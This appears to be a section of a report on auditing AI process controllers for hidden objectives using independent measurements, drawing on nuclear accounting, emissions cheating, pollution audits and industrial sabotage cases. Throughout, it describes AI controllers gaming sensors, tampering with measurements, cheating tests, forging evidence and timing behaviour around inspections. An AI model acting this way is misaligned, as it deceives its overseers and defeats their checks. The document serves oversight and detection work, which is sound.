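Disbelief caused much of the delay. The US Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005), a safety bulletin on the inquiry, reports that staff at every level thought such a loss was impossible and blamed a paperwork error. They saw THORP as a "new plant" with all-welded pipes, although it had been running for 11 years and had suffered a similar leak in 1998. They also assumed that the alarm in the sump, the low point of the cell floor, would warn them of any leak.

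The sump gauge was stuck. Livens and Bodel's *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector* reports that it had been in a "low" alarm state for 85% of the time since 2000 and that staff had grown used to this. Samples from the sumps contained uranium, at 50 grams per litre in August 2004 and at similar or lower concentrations in November and February. *Culture clubbed*, Nuclear Engineering International's summary of the separate investigation by the UK's Health and Safety Executive, reports that nobody acted on any of these results. The August result had been sent by fax because a computer link was down, and staff entered it into the system only around the time they found the leak.

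The organisation of the work added to the delay. Accountancy figures could take over a month to produce after a campaign ended. They were meant to show that the plant was meeting its non-proliferation commitments, not to find leaks. Operations managers didn't know how worried the safeguards staff were until the third bad result. When a camera inspection was requested, the managers responsible for the shift team hadn't been told why and put it off until after the weekend.

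THORP is good evidence for mass balances. The plant's balance was not designed to find broken pipes, but it found one because a balance responds to a loss whatever the cause. This is valuable when an auditor doesn't know what to look for. But nobody was trying to hide the leak, and the leaked liquid contained 160 to 190 kg of plutonium, depending on the account, which is at least 20 times the IAEA's detection goal. Lyman notes that the operator and European inspectors had described near-real-time accounting at THORP as "fully operational" in 2001.

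The staff's reaction is probably the part that applies best to AI controllers. They trusted the plant, so they doubted the unexpected number. Operators who have seen an AI run a column well for four years may also doubt an unexpected number.

### Why more readings don't remove a bias

Averaging n independent readings divides the random error by √n, because that error differs from one reading to the next. Averaging does not reduce a bias, which is the same in every reading.

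The yearly uncertainty in the weekly plutonium balances depends heavily on whether their errors are independent. If each week's error of 1.4 kg is independent, 52 of them combine to about 10 kg over a year. If all of the error comes from one miscalibrated instrument, the total is 75 kg, and the weekly balances are no better over the year than a single annual one. Hakkila and colleagues found a similar effect in the plutonium store. The uncertainty in its contents was 5.4 kg if staff recalibrated the concentration instrument after each measurement and 10.9 kg if they did not, because frequent recalibration gives each tank its own error and some of these errors cancel.

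Suppose engineers want to know whether the boilers burn more fuel than they should. At a demand of 100 t/h, the lowest possible fuel use is 7.50 t/h, and at a 60/40 split the boilers burn 7.52 t/h. Hourly readings scatter by 1%, so the average of a year's readings has a random error of only about 0.01%, which looks small enough to detect an excess of 0.27%.

But suppose the meter also has an unknown bias of up to 0.5% in either direction. The long-run average reading could then be anywhere from 7.46 to 7.54 at an even split, and from 7.48 to 7.56 at 60/40. A reading of 7.50 is compatible with either split, and another year of data wouldn't show which is correct. The engineers could be certain of an excess only if the split were about 69/31 or more uneven.

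A constant meter bias does not affect the CUSUM of total fuel, because the method compares the meter's readings with its own earlier readings and the bias cancels. If the engineers have no baseline from before the preference began, they have to compare the reading with the true best figure, and the difference then includes the full bias.

Choosing a better measurement helps more than taking extra readings. With a fuel meter on each boiler, a bias of 0.5% is too small to hide the difference between 4.56 and 2.96 t/h. Engineers can also swap the two meters to see whether a difference comes from meter error, which would move with the meter. Measuring total fuel requires more accurate calibration, so it matters who owns and calibrates the meter.

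### Objectives that leave every balance intact

A balance covers whatever crosses a boundary drawn around some equipment. If an AI controller sent steam to a user the operators didn't know about, or vented gas to keep a favoured unit running, a good enough balance would show the loss. The 60/40 split is harder to find because everything is accounted for: the fuel goes into the boilers, the steam comes out, and the extra 0.02 t/h leaves as heat in the flue gas. A balance around each boiler closes too, so only a comparison with the best possible operation shows the excess.

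Some preferences don't even cause an excess. Suppose two identical pumps supply a cooling circuit, one at a time, and the operators have asked the controller to share the work between them. A controller that nearly always runs pump 1 moves as much water and uses as much electricity as one that alternates. Until pump 1 starts to wear out, every mass and energy balance closes, however accurate the meters are and wherever engineers draw the boundary. Running hours don't appear in any balance, but a counter on each pump would show the preference within days.

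## Measurements the controller does not supply or influence

A running-hours counter shows if a controller nearly always runs pump 1, as long as the count is right. If the controller keeps the count, or the counter logs start commands instead of the time the motor actually runs, the count reflects only what the controller reports. An independent measurement is one that the controller does not supply or influence, and is not rewarded on. It can expose false readings and cover quantities for which nobody gave the controller a target.

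### What independence requires

Suppose the owner of the two boilers wants an independent check on boiler B's fuel use. They could fit a second flow meter that has its own sensor and works on a different principle from the first. For example, one meter could use pressure drop and the other ultrasound. Such meters are less likely to fail in the same way. Even with separate sensors, two meters that take their pressure signals through the same small tube can both be wrong if the tube blocks, and their agreement could falsely reassure the owner.

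The second meter also needs its own wiring and network. If its signal reaches the operators through the controller's software, anything that can alter the first reading can alter the second. In *Hide and Seek*, Giraldo, Urbina and colleagues (2019) worked out which parts of a control loop a monitor has to trust. They call the case where neither the controller nor the sensors are trustworthy "game over", because false readings can then justify any command. When the sensors are trustworthy but the controller and actuators may not be, a detector that predicts the plant's response will usually pick up the problem. The exception is a rare kind of interference whose effects cancel out in every measured quantity.

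When a controller has a covert objective, usually only the controller is at fault and nobody has tampered with the sensors or actuators, so a detector that looks for such tampering has nothing to find. Independent sensors make detection possible by giving operators measurements the controller does not supply or influence, but somebody still has to judge whether the controller's choices were right.

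How a check meter is calibrated and who looks after it matter as much as how it is wired. A technician who finds a 1% difference between the check meter and the controller's meter may adjust the check meter to match, which destroys the evidence it was installed to collect. The person who looks after the check meter should have no stake in the result, which rules out the AI's vendor and probably the manager who argued for buying the AI.

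It is easy to leave a check meter out of the controller's reward function, but harder to keep it from influencing the controller over time. The meter still shapes the controller if engineers retrain whenever it shows a discrepancy, or if they try five versions and keep the one with the best meter reading.

Finally, the controller should be unable to predict when someone will take the measurement. A policy that reads only pressures and flows has no access to the schedule, though connecting a portable meter might disturb a flow in a way it could respond to. A language-model agent could read about the visit in the maintenance plan. Visiting at random times prevents this, but many visits may be needed. If a controller spares boiler B 10% of the time, it takes 29 random visits to have a 95% chance of observing this at least once. A permanently installed meter removes the need for visits.

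### When the controller can move the reading

A controller rewarded on a sensor may learn to influence the reading instead of the quantity behind it. Write the reading as

y = z + b(a)

where z is the true value, a stands for the controller's actions and b for the error those actions cause. Engineers usually treat a sensor's error as fixed or random, in which case b doesn't depend on a. Where it does, a reward based on y pays as much for a degree of error as for a degree of real heat. If the error is cheaper to produce, training will favour it.

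Suppose a controller has to heat a tank of liquid from 20°C to 60°C with as little steam as possible, and the only thermometer sits near the heating coil. If the controller slows the stirrer, hot liquid collects around the thermometer, which reads 60°C while the tank averages 52°C. The liquid has warmed by 32 degrees instead of 40, so the controller has met its target with a fifth less steam. It could do this without representing thermometers or deception.

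A second thermometer in the outlet pipe would show the shortfall. If the engineers added its reading to the reward, they would prevent this particular trick, but training would then favor any conditions that produce good readings on both thermometers.

How likely this is depends on where the controller learned. A simulator that treats the tank as perfectly mixed has one temperature everywhere, so a policy trained on it has no such error to exploit. The Yokkaichi and Fadhili controllers both trained on simulators. A controller that keeps learning in the real plant is more likely to learn to exploit one, because real sensors have flaws that nobody modelled.

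*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) describes a more thorough version of the problem, measurement tampering, in which an AI system manipulates several measurements to create the illusion of a good result. An everyday example from the paper is a programming model that forces the tests on its code to pass instead of completing the task.

"Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering" provides four sets of text examples for testing detectors. In one, short computer programs act on a "vault" that initially contains a diamond, and three measurements then check whether the diamond is still there. An honest program leaves the diamond in place. A tampering program might remove it, leave a rock of the same hardness and rewrite the other two checks so that they still pass. In another set, an AI in a story has to earn a sum of money, and an auditor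 checks the bank's website, telephones the bank and examines the transactions. Some of the AIs plan to forge this evidence.

The detector begins as a model that accurately predicts the measurements, including tampered ones. The researchers hoped that such a model would already contain information about whether tampering had occurred, and tried to turn it into a detector of the real outcome. They used "trusted" examples, which were simple enough to rule out tampering, and "untrusted" ones, where passing measurements might be genuine or fake. The vault set has 5,000 trusted examples and 20,000 untrusted ones, and 10% of the untrusted examples are fakes that pass all three checks. The researchers test whether the detector scores genuine passes higher than fake ones.

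Their techniques beat simple baselines on most of the sets but fell short of the best possible performance. The researchers wrote the tampering into the examples themselves, so the work doesn't show how often a trained system would tamper. Vaid's more recent experiments, in which AI agents cheated to pass visible tests, suggest that such systems at least have an incentive to tamper.

A plant's records of manual operation are a natural counterpart to the trusted examples, because the operators understood each action and had no reason to manipulate the temperature readings. An engineer could train a model on those records and on records of the AI's operation, then look for readings that agree with one another for some reason other than the true state of the process. Nobody in these sources has tried this on plant data. Where a separate thermometer will fit, installing one is simpler than training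 a model.

### Three diesel cars on the road

The best evidence for independent measurement comes from pollution control. These cases involve concealment by people and firms rather than AI systems, although in the first case they used a controller's software to do it.

In 2012 the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, wanted to show European legislators that diesel cars could meet strict limits on nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that contribute to smog. Diesels in Europe were emitting far more NOx on the road than in laboratory tests. The United States had tighter limits, so the ICCT looked for a team to test diesels sold there. West Virginia University proposed a budget of about $194,000, with several options, and received about $69,000, according to *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance*, a presentation by the university's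 team (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

The team tested two Volkswagens and a BMW in California between March and May 2013. Each car carried a portable analyser that sampled exhaust at the tailpipe and, according to the university's news service, WVU Today, ran on its own battery or small generator. The team checked the analyser against a state laboratory's equipment by running both on one of the Volkswagens. The road routes covered motorways, hills and three cities, and included part of the Los Angeles drive from which engineers had derived a standard laboratory cycle in the 1970s.

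| Car | NOx in the laboratory (limit 0.044 g/km) | NOx on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 0.022 g/km | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 0.016 g/km | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | no result | at or below the limit, except on rural uphill roads |

Official testing had missed this because software in the cars detected when a test was under way and switched to a cleaner mode. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015), a briefing for the US Congress, explains that manufacturers had to test cars after production and that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tested a few dozen more each year in its own laboratory. The laboratory had its own instruments and staff, so it met most of the conditions for independence, but it failed the one on timing because the cars could detect when they were being measured.

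The road test did not establish the cause. The team presented its data in March 2014 and delivered its final report that May. Volkswagen blamed a software problem and in December offered a voluntary recall to fix it. Scientific American's *The Science behind the Volkswagen Emissions Scandal* reports that the EPA threatened to withdraw its approval of the company's diesel cars before Volkswagen admitted what the software did. Volkswagen's engineers admitted this to the California regulator on 3 September 2015, almost 16 months after the final report and more than two years after the tests. The software was in nearly half a million American cars and reportedly in 11 million worldwide.

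A plant owner who asks a vendor to explain a reading could face a similar delay, and has less leverage than a regulator who can stop sales. A contract that lets the owner switch off the AI until the vendor explains the reading would help.

Since at least 2011, European researchers had found diesels from various makers well over the limit on the road, in one study by up to 14 times. High readings alone could therefore mean that laboratory tests were unrealistic or that the technology wasn't good enough. The BMW showed that a diesel could mostly comply on the same roads as the Volkswagens, and Yacobucci concludes that technical feasibility does not seem to explain Volkswagen's decision. The equivalent for an AI controller would be a similar unit under conventional control, measured with the same instrument on the same days.

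Carder and colleagues later suggested that regulators use "surprise" or regularly changed driving cycles. These would make a test harder to detect, though a car could still detect the laboratory's rollers. Measuring during ordinary use avoids this problem because there is no separate test for the software to detect.

### Who pays the auditor

A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when somebody other than the plant chooses and pays the person who takes the measurements. Since 1996, the state's more polluting factories had needed a yearly audit by an outside firm, which the factory hired. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type in the trial, cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably skipped measurements altogether.

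In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator on 473 factories over two years. They left 240 under the old system and put 233 under a new one, in which they assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on how closely their figures matched these re-measurements.

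Towards the end of the trial, the colleges also re-measured factories under the old system. Auditors had put 7% of these factories over the legal limit for particulates in boiler exhaust, but the colleges put 59% over it. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously below the limit, with about 73% of them between 75% and 100% of it, compared with only 19% of the colleges' readings.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it wasn't. The improvement held among firms that audited factories under both systems, when the researchers compared each firm's reports under one with its reports under the other. Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest factories. Some false reporting continued under the new system. Auditors placed 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, where 14% of the colleges' readings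 fell.

The trial introduced all these changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Re-measuring only 20% of readings can still be a strict check, because a team could audit up to 15 factories a year. A team that falsified all 15 reports, each with a 20% chance of a follow-up, would escape every follow-up only 3.5% of the time. The regulator evidently liked the results, as it was changing its rules to make audits independent, according to 3ie, which helped fund the trial.

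The auditors under the old system were separate firms that could have taken accurate readings, but they had no reason to report them. A plant that lets its AI vendor install, calibrate and interpret the check meters puts the vendor in much the same position.

Readings that cluster near a limit are a less useful warning sign for AI controllers, because a good controller often runs there on purpose to save energy. Duflo and colleagues considered a similar explanation, that factories were cleaning up just enough to comply, and ruled it out because the colleges' readings didn't cluster. A plant would also need a second set of readings to distinguish efficient operation from false reporting.

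The fall in pollution would be harder to reproduce with an AI controller. Factories presumably cleaned up because they expected the regulator to learn their true emissions and punish them. That threat doesn't deter a trained policy. Engineers could penalise it in training for failing an inspection, but the inspection would then be part of its reward and no longer independent. The owner therefore has to act on the measurements, because measuring alone won't improve the controller's behaviour.

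### Checking chimneys from space

China required its coal power stations to meet new limits on sulphur dioxide by July 2014. Monitors in the chimneys sent hourly readings to public websites, but the stations operated the monitors. Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, compared these readings with measurements from a NASA satellite, which the stations could not adjust.

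They collected monitor data from 256 power stations in four provinces. The satellite measures all the sulphur dioxide in an area, whatever its source, so for the comparison they used 35 fairly isolated stations, each of which had at least half of all generating capacity within 35 kilometres. They then estimated how both measurements changed after the deadline, allowing for season and, in the satellite data, for weather.

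| Region | New limit (mg/m³) | Change in stations' own monitors | Change in satellite measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less polluted | 200 | −32.5% | −20.8% |
| Highly polluted or populous | 50 | −50.9% | +0.4% |

The paper calculates these changes on a logarithmic scale, which overstates large falls. In ordinary percentages, the monitor readings fell by about 28% and 40%.

In the regions with the looser limit, satellite readings fell about 0.64 times as much as the monitors' readings, confirming a real improvement. At that ratio, satellite readings in the stricter regions should have fallen by about 33% on the paper's scale. They showed no change, with a standard error of 10 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The evidence is still fairly thin, because only 190 of the 901 monthly observations came from the stricter regions.

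Karplus and colleagues consider falsified or selectively omitted readings plausible in the stricter regions. Stations there often reported much better compliance after a few weeks of missing data, and the penalties for falsifying data had historically been lower than those for exceeding the limit. Nearby factories did not explain the discrepancy, since their own monitors showed no significant change. But about half the stations in these regions were still reporting readings over the limit two years later, so falsification was far from universal.

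Another explanation is that managers may have shifted generation to boilers without monitors, which some stations had. Every published reading would then be true. A controller could do the same by accident if its reward covers only metered equipment, because its score would not count any harm it shifts to unmetered equipment.

The satellite also shows that independent measurements can be less detailed. The stations could not influence it, but it could examine only 35 of the 256 and could not measure individual boilers. A factory's nearest equivalent is the gas supplier's billing meter. Another company owns and calibrates the meter, and the controller's reward does not depend on it. But it measures the whole site, so the slight excess at a 60/40 split would probably be too small to distinguish from the meter's error.

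### What a separate safety system can see

Many hazardous plants already have a second set of sensors, because they keep the safety system separate from ordinary control. In a well-separated design, the safety system has its own transmitters, logic and shut-off valves, and the controller can't change its settings. Suppose the boilers' header normally runs at 10 bar and the safety system cuts off the fuel at 12. It will do so whether a stuck valve, a badly trained policy or a saboteur raised the pressure, and nobody has to identify the cause first.

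A safety system with its own transmitter limits the damage a covert objective can do, and the transmitter also provides an independent measurement. If the control transmitter shows 10.0 bar for a week while the safety transmitter shows 10.8, something is wrong with one of them or with what the controller is doing near it. Plotting the difference costs almost nothing because the hardware is already there. The data should leave the safety system through a one-way link so that an intruder can't use the connection to get in.

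But a safety system checks whether the process stays within set limits, not why the controller acts as it does. On a boiler it typically watches for high pressure, low water and loss of flame, and a 60/40 split causes none of these. A controller could hold the header at 11.8 bar for years without a trip. Penalising trips in training would have the same effect as penalising alarms, and the safety record would look excellent whatever else the controller was pursuing. The safety system can also itself be a target, as one of the industrial sabotage cases shows.

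### Official guidance

The most authoritative guidance on AI in industrial plants is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with eight other agencies, including counterparts in Australia, Germany and the United Kingdom. Operational technology means the computers and devices that run physical processes. The guidance is voluntary.

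Several of its recommendations would help to detect a covert objective, although it makes them for other reasons. It suggests training staff to check AI outputs against other sources, such as vibration or temperature sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. It also recommends that plants log the AI's inputs and outputs under an identity separate from those of other users, keep a record of a known good state, and set thresholds at which control returns to a non-AI system. It advises them to negotiate the right to disable AI features and to ask vendors to disclose any sign that the AI can act inappropriately.

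It advises plants to limit AI control that has no person in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. The Yokkaichi controller, which moves its valves without approval, is the kind of use this advice covers. It also says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

The guidance lists ten risks, including model drift, poor data and operators who rely too much on the AI. The list isn't meant to be exhaustive, but it omits the risk of a controller that pursues the wrong goal effectively. The advice about alternative sensors is correspondingly brief, with little on who should own them or whether their readings may be used to train the AI. The guidance also recommends continually refining AI models with new plant data. If a plant included its check meters' readings in that data, the meters would gradually stop being an independent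 check on the AI.

Binding rules may start with more basic matters than auditing the purposes of controllers, because some utilities have yet to set passwords on their devices. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports that in October an industry coalition asked CISA for a directive on the security of operational technology that federal agencies own. The coalition cited recent attacks on hundreds of American water systems, where some of the affected devices had default passwords or none.

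### Choosing what to measure

A second meter helps only if someone has chosen the right quantity to measure. In the pollution cases, the law had already named the pollutants, and high readings in Europe gave the ICCT a further clue. The ICCT didn't need to suspect Volkswagen, and had commissioned the study to show that clean diesels were feasible. But the study would not have revealed the NOx emissions if its analyser had measured only carbon dioxide.

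No law specifies which quantities an auditor of an AI controller should measure, so the auditor has to work them out from the plant. A sensible start is to list the controller's degrees of freedom and ask what would physically differ if it always used each one in the same way. For example, how the controller splits load between boilers affects each boiler's fuel use, running temperature and wear, which the auditor can check with meters or inspections.

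A controller with thirty valves and three targets has roughly 27 degrees of freedom. If each affects four quantities, the auditor has about 108 quantities to measure. Two portable instruments, moved every week, would take just over a year to measure them all. The auditor could easily miss a preference that appears only at high demand, because demand might be low during the one week when an instrument is measuring the quantity it affects.

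Adding sensors won't help if the plant already has the data it needs but nobody has thought to analyze it in the right way. Suppose a controller uses its most aggressive settings only during the night shift, when fewer people are in the control room, because operators intervened more often by day during its training. The plant's records could already contain all the accurate, independent readings needed to detect this, but someone would have to think of sorting them by shift.

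## Industrial sabotage cases: what operators saw and what gave it away

Saboteurs have several times used control equipment for purposes its operators did not know about. Three cases have good public records: a sewage network in Australia in 2000, a uranium enrichment plant in Iran up to 2010, and a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia in 2017. These cases are the best evidence of what a hidden purpose looks like from a control room and how long people take to suspect one, although none involved an AI controller and the commands came from an outsider each time.

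### Sewage at Maroochy

Maroochy Shire in Queensland had 142 sewage pumping stations, each with a small computer that received commands and sent alarms by radio. Staff monitored them all from two central computers. In early 2000, when the control system was new, pumps stopped when they should have been running, alarms failed to reach the central computers, and stations lost contact.

The screens showed problems, but they were the kind that new systems have. In *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*, Abrams and Weiss cite Robert Stringfellow, the engineer in charge of the network, who recalled that at first it was easier to blame installation errors. After staff reinstalled all the software, the stations' settings kept changing in ways the system could not have caused by itself.

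The cause was Vitek Boden, who had supervised the installation for the contractor Hunter Watertech. He resigned in December 1999, and the council turned him down for a job a month later. He then drove around the district with a laptop and a radio, sending commands to the pumps. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage ran into parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel.

Hunter Watertech assigned an employee, Mr Yager, to find the fault, and he began recording all the radio traffic. The disruptive messages seemed to come from station 14, but when he went there he found it working properly, with no sign of tampering. He gave the real station a new number, so that any further message from "station 14" had to be false. Such messages arrived on 16 March, and he blocked them for a while before the intruder switched to another number.

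By 23 April police suspected Boden and had him under surveillance. That evening somebody disabled the alarms at four stations, and about an hour after the last intrusion officers stopped Boden's car and found the equipment. Records on the laptop matched the times in Yager's log, and the faults stopped with the arrest. Abrams and Weiss also repeat a version in which police caught Boden by chance in a traffic stop, which is hard to reconcile with the surveillance.

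The sources disagree about when the attack started. Idaho National Laboratory's *Insider Attack on the Maroochy Shire Sewerage Control System in 2000* (2025) dates the first faults to late January, the first offence alleged in court to 9 February, and the first offence for which Boden was convicted to about 28 February. The attack therefore lasted between eight weeks and three months.

At his trial, Boden argued that malfunctions or staff mistakes could have caused some of the messages. He pointed to identical messages from other addresses that the prosecution didn't attribute to him. Engineers testified that maintenance staff had sent those while trying to undo the damage. Repairs and sabotage had left much the same record, and an investigator of an AI controller could face a similar problem if operators have been correcting its actions by hand.

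### Centrifuges at Natanz

The Natanz plant enriches uranium in gas centrifuges, machines with very fast rotors, and connects them in groups of 164 called cascades. Stuxnet was malicious software that took over some of the plant's controllers. Falliere, O Murchu and Chien (2011) concluded in *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, an analysis for the security company Symantec, that Stuxnet was meant to change how controllers behaved and hide the changes from the operator.

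The fullest account of the effect on the plant is *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), by Ralph Langner, a control-system security specialist. It describes two separate attacks. The earlier one was designed to raise the gas pressure in the centrifuges while the control room and its alarm software received a recording of normal readings. The later one, from 2009, changed the rotors' speed. It raised their speed from 63,000 revolutions a minute to as much as 84,600 for 15 minutes. About a month later, it slowed them almost to a standstill and brought them back up over 50 minutes. Any screen that displayed rotor speed would have kept showing the normal value.

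During either attack, the plant's record would have matched that of a healthy plant, so no analysis of the record alone could have detected the attack. But Langner points out that staff could have heard the second attack if they had taken off their ear protection in the centrifuge hall. Listening would have given them a measurement that the controller neither supplied nor altered. However, the speed changes took up only 65 minutes in every 54 days, or less than 0.1% of the time, so staff would have needed about 3,600 random visits to have a 95% chance of being present for one.

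Broken rotors didn't give the attack away either, because rotors had broken before. The centrifuges were an old, unreliable design, and Iran had built a protection system that isolated failed machines while the rest kept running. Failed centrifuges appeared on the operators' screens as grey dots, which are visible even in official press photographs. Langner thinks the attackers limited the damage on purpose, because engineers would have traced a mass failure to its cause fairly easily.

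IAEA inspectors visited the Natanz plant and counted cascades. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) collects their counts for one section of the plant, which had 18 cascades.

| Date | Enriching uranium | Under vacuum, not enriching | Disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2009 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| August 2009 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| November 2009 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
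| February 2010 | 6 | at most 1 | at least 11 |

Albright and colleagues infer that about 1,000 centrifuges broke and had to be replaced in late 2009 or early 2010. Officials close to the IAEA told them that normal failures could reach 10% a year. At that rate, the 8,692 centrifuges installed at the peak would lose about 220 in three months, so 1,000 is four or five times the usual number.

The count showed that something was wrong, but not the cause. A batch of badly made centrifuges could have produced the same count, although Albright and colleagues wonder why bad machines would have run for so long first. Production of enriched uranium rose significantly over those same three months, so the plant's output did not reveal a problem. The link to Stuxnet is still unproven. Langner accepts that the problems in the inspectors' 2009 reports could have had another cause, and nobody has published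 how many controllers were infected.

The later version of the software spread between computers far more freely than the first, and in 2010 a little-known Belarusian antivirus firm, VirusBlokAda, found it more or less by accident. The head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization said Iranian vigilance had caught the virus before it could do harm, but the country's president admitted to problems with "a limited number of our centrifuges". A former member of Iran's computer emergency team told Langner that the team ran no tests of its own that year and followed his group's published findings.

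In *Stuxnet 0.5*, McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues at Symantec later identified an older version and found that it was in circulation by November 2007, at least two years before anyone recognised what Stuxnet was. It is unclear how much of that time this version spent inside the plant.

### The safety system at Petro Rabigh

The third target was a safety system, which many plants keep separate from ordinary control. Petro Rabigh, a refining and petrochemical company in Saudi Arabia, used Triconex safety controllers made by Schneider Electric. Intruders reached them with malicious software now called Triton. The process ran normally while the intruders interfered with the equipment that should act in an emergency, so operators would have seen nothing unusual on their screens. Julian Gutmanis, who worked on the investigation, said the worst case was a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide.

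Idaho National Laboratory's *Triton Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022) describes two shutdowns at the refinery. On 2 June 2017, one safety controller tripped and halted the refinery. Engineers blamed a mechanical fault, and the plant restarted after seven days. On 4 August, six controllers tripped because the programs in their redundant processors, which should match, failed a validation check. The second shutdown lasted ten days and cost about $938,000 in revenue. Investigators looking into it found the malware.

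Gutmanis thinks the intruders probably never meant to cause a shutdown. He also blames the manufacturer for the two months lost in between. In Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019), he says that Schneider Electric examined the failed system in June, thought the problem was mechanical and missed several warning signs. Schneider Electric gives a different account in the same article. It says that it had nobody on site, that the customer removed the processors and sent them to its laboratory, and that cutting the power had erased their memory. The laboratory found no fault and returned them.

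The two accounts contradict each other about who was there, but in both, investigators checked whether the controller worked, not why it had tripped. By then the intruders had been in the company's network since at least May, or since 2014 according to Robert Lee of the security company Dragos.

Experts from the manufacturer stress that the safety controller shut the plant down as designed, according to Control Engineering's *Advice from the Triton cybersecurity incident*. That is fair, and this is the only one of the three cases in which the plant's own equipment raised the alarm. But the check compares copies of a program, so it would presumably have passed if the intruders had left matching copies in all the processors.

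### Why ordinary explanations came first

| | Maroochy | Natanz | Petro Rabigh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screens and alarms | Faults, missing alarms | Normal readings, routine breakages | Normal until the shutdowns |
| Physical effect | Stopped pumps, spilled sewage | Overstressed rotors | Compromised safety controllers |
| Time before recognition | 8 weeks to 3 months | 2 years or more | At least 3 months |
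| Early explanation | Installation errors | Probably poor centrifuges | Mechanical fault |
| Exposed by | Recorded radio traffic | Outside antivirus firm | Failed program check |

No alarm on a process reading exposed any of these cases. Yager's recordings came closest to monitoring by the plant, but he started them only after the trouble began. Outsiders exposed both the sabotage at Natanz and Volkswagen's emissions cheating. These cases are weak evidence against the more sensitive detectors in the research literature, because none of the accounts mentions a plant using one.

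Sabotage is so rare that the engineers were right to suspect ordinary faults first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds of sabotage behind any unexplained fault are 1 to 10,000. A fault that comes back after a repair might be 20 times as likely under sabotage as under an ordinary fault. That raises the odds to 1 to 500, so an engineer who keeps blaming the installation will still nearly always be right.

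The odds of sabotage change when someone runs a test that the ordinary explanation should pass. If bad installation was the problem at Maroochy, reinstalling everything should have fixed it. Suppose settings are 5,000 times as likely to keep changing after a clean installation with an intruder as without one. Seeing them change would then turn odds of 500 to 1 against sabotage into 10 to 1 in favour. Centrifuge breakages could not shift the odds this way, because poor manufacturing would explain the hundredth breakage as easily as the first.

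At Petro Rabigh, the laboratory's failure to find a fault should have counted somewhat against a mechanical cause, but unplugging the controller had already erased the best evidence, which was in its memory. An engineer who thinks sabotage very unlikely can still copy a controller's memory before unplugging it, which takes little effort and lets investigators check for sabotage later. For an AI controller, the equivalent is to save the exact version that was running, along with its inputs and commands.

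Nobody has counted how often AI controllers have covert objectives. They are probably more common than sabotage, because sabotage requires an enemy, while a covert objective can result from an oversight, such as a forgotten penalty or a flawed simulator, and oversights are common.

### An intruder and an authorised controller

All three intruders had to do things that the plant's own equipment would never do. Boden had to pose as a pumping station. A monitoring computer infected with Stuxnet contacted the controllers every five seconds to request data that no legitimate program used, and Langner's laboratory noticed this soon after it started looking. At Petro Rabigh, antivirus software had flagged a password-stealing tool. Idaho National Laboratory counts 41 observable signs before the second shutdown and rates 14 of them as easy to notice.

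A boiler controller whose objective favors a 60/40 split leaves no such signs. It is authorized to control the fuel valves, its commands come from the right address, and its readings are accurate. Renumbering a station, as Yager did, would reveal nothing. Three processors running the same approved policy would pass the check that shut down the Petro Rabigh plant. Because there is no intrusion to detect, a clean security audit is not evidence about the controller's objective.

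An exception is an objective that somebody planted by altering the reward function or the training data. That person may have left traces, but the traces would be on the developer's computers, perhaps from years before the controller reached the plant.

Physical counts transfer better to the boiler case, since they don't depend on anyone breaking in. The inspectors' method would mean counting repairs on each boiler. Suppose the two boilers together need eight repairs a year, divided in proportion to their load. To tell a 60/40 split from an even one, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detection, the owner would need about 210 repairs, or 26 years of records. Natanz had thousands of identical machines, so an excess showed up within months.

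The owner of the boilers has true readings, which the engineers at Natanz lacked, and has more access to the controller than any investigator had to an intruder. The faults at Maroochy stopped when the police arrested Boden, which was strong evidence that he had caused them. An owner can run a similar test on an AI controller at any time by switching to conventional control and seeing whether the pattern stops. The owner can also run a copy of the controller on a simulator or inspect its internals, though this may not be possible if the vendor runs it on its own servers. Boden changed his station number once Yager was on to him. A language-model agent that reads the maintenance log might also react to being investigated, but a fixed policy that only maps pressures to valve positions won't.

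### The cases nobody has found

These three cases are known because something went wrong for the saboteur. Boden repeated his intrusions until investigators had a log to match against his laptop. Stuxnet's later version spread too widely, and the software at Petro Rabigh triggered a plant shutdown.

The earlier version of Stuxnet was a more careful attack. In 2007 someone submitted a sample to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many antivirus programs, but no company understood what it was. Langner says that without the cruder version, the earlier one might never have come to light. But The Langner Group's announcement of the report, *Langner's final Stuxnet analysis comes with surprises* (2013), says it never would have.

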